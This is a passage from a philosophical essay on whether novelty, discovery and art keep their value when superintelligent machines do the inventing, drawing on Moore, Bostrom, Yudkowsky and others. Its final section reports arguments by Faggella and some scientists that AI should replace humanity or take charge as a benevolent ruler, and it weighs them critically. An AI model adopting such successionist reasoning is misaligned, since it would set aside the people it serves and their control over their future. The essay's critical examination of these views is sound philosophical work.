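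He didn't think that all the value was in the viewer's mind, however. He held that a whole can be worth more than its parts would be separately, and so gave it the value

a + b + c,

where in this case a is the value of admiring something beautiful, whether or not it exists, b is the value of its existing, and c is an extra value that arises only when someone admires a beautiful thing that is really there. Moore gave no numbers, but suppose that a is 5, b is 0 and c is 3. A painting that someone vividly imagines then yields 5, and a real one that she sees and admires yields 8. A thousand unseen paintings yield nothing, and neither do a thousand more.

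Moore also valued true belief. He imagined a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company that he mistakenly believes are real. Moore judged a universe containing only this person to be much worse than one where the scenery and company exist. Someone who is moved by a singer's heartbreak, not knowing that a machine invented both the singer and the heartbreak, makes a milder version of the same mistake. Her pleasure and the melody are real, but on Moore's view her mistake makes the experience less valuable.

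### Pleasure or a longer list

Hedonists think that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. For them, a new symphony is worth only the pleasure it leads to, and an old symphony or a harmless drug that gives as much pleasure is just as good. Hedonists will usually still welcome new things, because people get tired of old ones and new medicines relieve pain. But if a superintelligence learned to stop people getting tired of things, hedonists would have much less reason to want anything new.

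Sidgwick argued for hedonism partly on the grounds that we need a common scale for comparing goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought no theory with several ultimate goods could justify a definite way of weighing them against one another. That is a problem for anyone comparing a lost craft with a thousand new proofs. Moore replied that philosophers shouldn't look for unity and system "at the expense of truth", which is fair, but it doesn't help us weigh different goods. Hedonists have a problem too, since nobody knows how to measure the pleasure a proof will give people over the next five hundred years.

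Perfectionists hold that certain states or activities are good whatever people feel about them, usually because they develop human abilities. Objective-list theorists think that several things are good for people in themselves, often including knowledge, achievement, beauty and friendship. On either view, understanding a new theorem can make someone better off even if she doesn't much enjoy it.

Whether new works add value depends on what is on the list. Moore included the appreciation of beauty but saw no separate value in achievement or in creating beautiful things. On his list, a listener who fully appreciates Beethoven's Fifth Symphony may gain as much from it as from an equally good new symphony. But he thought different kinds of beauty call for different emotions, which is a reason to want new kinds of music and not just more of it. He also thought appreciation requires perceiving the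 beauty, so someone who hears every note of the Fifth but none of the relations between them isn't appreciating the symphony. If a superintelligence wrote music too intricate for anyone to follow, human listeners would be in the same position.

If achievement is on the list, people could lose something important even as the stock of ideas and artifacts grew. When a machine proves a theorem, people gain the knowledge but haven't achieved anything, so a civilization might have many more theorems even though far fewer of its people had proved one.

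### Penicillin from another planet

Lederman, a philosopher, grew up thinking of discoveries as among the grand prizes of life, and he loved stories of polar exploration. When Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, he was devastated to find the flag Roald Amundsen had left there a month earlier. If machines make every discovery first, nobody will be able to lead a life of discovery. That would be an irreparable loss if discovery is valuable in its own right.

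Lederman partly wishes this argument were right, but he rejects it. If we learned that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life had been any worse, because he prevented a vast amount of human suffering and the aliens didn't. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about, whether that is the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem.

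The example convincingly shows that being first isn't what matters. But Fleming still found penicillin himself. Suppose he had instead copied the aliens' instructions from a crashed spaceship. The same patients would have lived, and we would be just as grateful, but most of us would probably think he had missed something. He missed working it out himself. The joy of discovery can't be all he missed, because we can imagine him feeling just as much joy. If this is right, finding something out for oneself has some value beyond its results, even when the finding is new only to the finder.

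A superintelligence needn't take this away. People solve crosswords although the answers are printed at the back, and a mathematician could work on a problem without asking the machine. The philosopher Bernard Suits described games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects", since it covers the race to the Pole as well as chess, and he thinks such projects could give people a sense of purpose when nobody needed their work. A reader of his essay objected that we enjoy watching a person jump high, but care about the product of intellectual work. Lederman replied that people might come to value different things. Chess fans already have to some extent, since they still follow Carlsen although Stockfish plays better. But a chess game has an opponent and a clock, and it's less clear that anyone would watch a person spend six years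 proving what a machine had already proved.

Working things out oneself isn't always worth much. In 1873 William Shanks calculated π by hand to 707 digits, but every digit from the 527th on was wrong. He later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of the prime numbers up to 110,000. By the 1940s a machine could have made the table in a day. Lederman is sad for Shanks but doesn't grieve for the end of calculation by hand. Few people do, probably because Shanks learned nothing from the six-hundredth digit about why π behaves as it does. But a student who proves a theorem unaided may learn a great deal, including things she wouldn't have noticed if someone had shown her the proof.

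None of this consoles Lederman much, because he was trained to produce knowledge and not merely to acquire it. He also fears losing the sense of being part of a shared effort, which artificial projects can't easily replace. He has that sense now because he understands enough of other people's research and art, though he calls his own field a little backwater. A superintelligence's projects might be as alien to him as ours are to a cockroach. New ideas can add to this loss, since the faster they come and the stranger they are, the fewer people will feel that the effort is theirs.

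Lederman nevertheless expects that a future without necessary work could be much better overall, because love, wonderful art and projects people chose for themselves would outweigh what they had lost. He compares his own feelings to those of the old people in Val Camonica, who miss the world of the dialects but don't want to go back to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal.

### Very long lives

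When people die and new generations replace them, old work is always new to someone. Every year, for example, millions of children hear Beethoven for the first time. If people live for thousands of years, they will need new work more.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers such lives in a world where technology has solved nearly every practical problem. He distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life. Sufficiently advanced technology could presumably abolish the feeling by adjusting people's brains. Someone who happily counted blades of grass for ten thousand years wouldn't be bored, but we might still think her life was boring.

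Bostrom observes that if a life is interesting because of how important its discoveries are, the most interesting part may be over very early. A baby finds out that there is a world, that objects continue to exist when out of sight, and that other people have minds. Nothing an adult learns in an ordinary year compares. Yet few adults would swap places with a baby, so a falling rate of great discoveries evidently doesn't ruin a life. This is some reassurance about living to a thousand, but less about living to a million, when the remaining discoveries might be very small.

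In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky thinks that the Culture, the best-known utopia in science fiction, fails this kind of test. The Culture is a rich and peaceful society in Iain Banks's novels, run by superintelligences called Minds. Its citizens live in perfect health for about four hundred years and then choose to die. Yudkowsky complains that their lives contain too little complex novelty and real challenge. They play very complicated games, but these have no lasting consequences. When citizens want something, a Mind provides it instead of telling them to work out how to get it. They also don't seem to become more intelligent with age, which he suspects is related to their decision to die.

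His complaint would still apply even if the Minds were producing wonderful science and art. A civilization can gain new ideas very quickly while its citizens' lives contain little that is new to them.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the Minds have taken the leading role. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who wins the war that the human children have supposedly come to fight. He thinks people might well prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without Minds overshadowing them. He would like people to grow into Minds themselves, at a pace that is good for them. One reader pointed out that somebody would want to grow as fast as possible, and would then overshadow everyone else just as the Minds do.

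Other readers defended the Culture. One argued that people need the Minds to protect them from conquerors, who have destroyed many real civilizations. The same reader argued that the Minds would gain from trading even with much less productive people. Another replied that the trade argument fails if the matter that supports a person could support another Mind instead, even when what they produce is thoughts.

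These arguments assume that people want the universe to need them, but many seem content to be needed by a few other people. Even that might change. Bostrom suggests that loving parents might leave much of the work of raising their children to robots with unbreakable patience. Lederman doubts this, because the value of people helping one another in small ways might outweigh the drawback that robots could do it better.

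Friendship is the most persuasive example of a good that doesn't lose value with repetition. Moore counted personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty among the greatest goods we can imagine, and neither obviously depends on novelty. The thousandth dinner with a friend isn't usually worse than the tenth. Suppose friendship and novelty are each worth 10 in the first century of a long life, and that friendship stays at 10 while novelty loses half its value every century. After a thousand years, friendship has contributed 100 and novelty just under 20. These numbers are invented, but if they are roughly right, the case for a long life doesn't depend on an endless supply of new art forms.

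Friends do need something to talk about, though. Two people who had told each other everything might have little left to say over the next ten thousand years. But small, personal things would be enough, such as a new joke or news of somebody's grandchild, and these needn't be new to anyone else. The efficient civilization could provide them without developing any new sciences.

The Culture also resembles a future that some people expect. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that many people she has met in San Francisco see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One, who works at a large AI lab, told her it wasn't the outcome he preferred, but he couldn't see any other.

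### Whose civilization?

Bostrom has also imagined people doing the inventing. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes a 2006 essay in which he asks the reader to imagine celebrating their 170th birthday, stronger than ever and having invented entirely new art forms. The inventor here was once an ordinary human, but other writers would be satisfied with inventors who had never been human.

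Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls for a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, by Sigal Samuel of Vox, describes a symposium Faggella organized in New York. He asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries for now. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, with kinds of bliss and moral value we can't even dream of, we should let it.

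Several prominent scientists have said similar things. The Turing Award winner Richard Sutton compares AIs to children and says in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* that he sees nothing sacred about human DNA. Martin Rees thinks the real tragedy would be to waste the chance of a vastly more diverse future, according to the notes to his interview with Faggella, The Trajectory's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier says that the few people who believe AI should take over from humanity hold very influential positions.

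A successor that filled the galaxy with new art would satisfy the "only if" claim if the claim is about civilization in general. But it might add nothing to human civilization, because people couldn't draw on its work if they were extinct. The same distinction applies to Alexander's galaxy of art-loving robots.

At the symposium, the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to be a tool that helps people flourish. His remark doesn't include an argument for this alternative, but Hughes (2026) gives one in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*. The philosopher Nicholas Agar wrote in 2010 that our values are anchored in who we are, so we have no reason to want abilities that would turn us into something else, and no obligation to create beings that would replace or govern us. Hughes, one of the four writers Agar was criticizing, still thinks this is a weak objection to gradual,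 democratic enhancement of people, but now considers it a strong objection to building alien machine minds.

That distinction may not reassure everyone. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people who reject replacement by machines still want posthumans to take over from our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of us. Torres considers it dangerous to hope for either outcome. Bakewell, in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be "Human"*, objects on humanist grounds to treating present humanity as something to leave behind.

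People disagree about this partly because it is hard to say when one civilization has turned into another. A monk from the year 1100 would understand little of modern physics, but we still think our civilization grew out of his. *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* proposes a "Shakespeare test" of whether a future civilization could still appreciate Shakespeare's plays. A civilization would fail the test only if its members' families, loves and quarrels were nothing like ours.

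This test is good at detecting one kind of loss, but a successor could pass it too easily. A superintelligence might understand *King Lear* better than any critic and never think of it again. A civilization continues partly because people teach its works to their children and keep arguing about them. Machines that did this would have a much better claim to be continuing ours than machines that only stored the plays.

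Faggella's argument also depends on whether the successor is conscious. If it isn't, then by Sidgwick's standard, and by Moore's later one, a galaxy full of its masterpieces would have no more value than the sealed vault. The title of Rees's interview includes this condition. Sidgwick left superhuman minds out of his account, partly because nobody could yet discuss scientifically how our actions might affect them. We may soon have to, but there is still no agreed test for machine consciousness.

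Even if the successor were conscious and its art were great, it wouldn't follow that people should make way for it. Joe Carlsmith, who works on AI alignment and the philosophy of value, suggests in The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"* that the successor should be a wiser civilization that uses AI. Faggella's own image of a torch allows for something like this, since one torch can light another without going out. To justify replacement, he would also have to show that the new minds couldn't flourish unless people gave up their place. There seems to be room for both, since the galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars and people so far depend on one.
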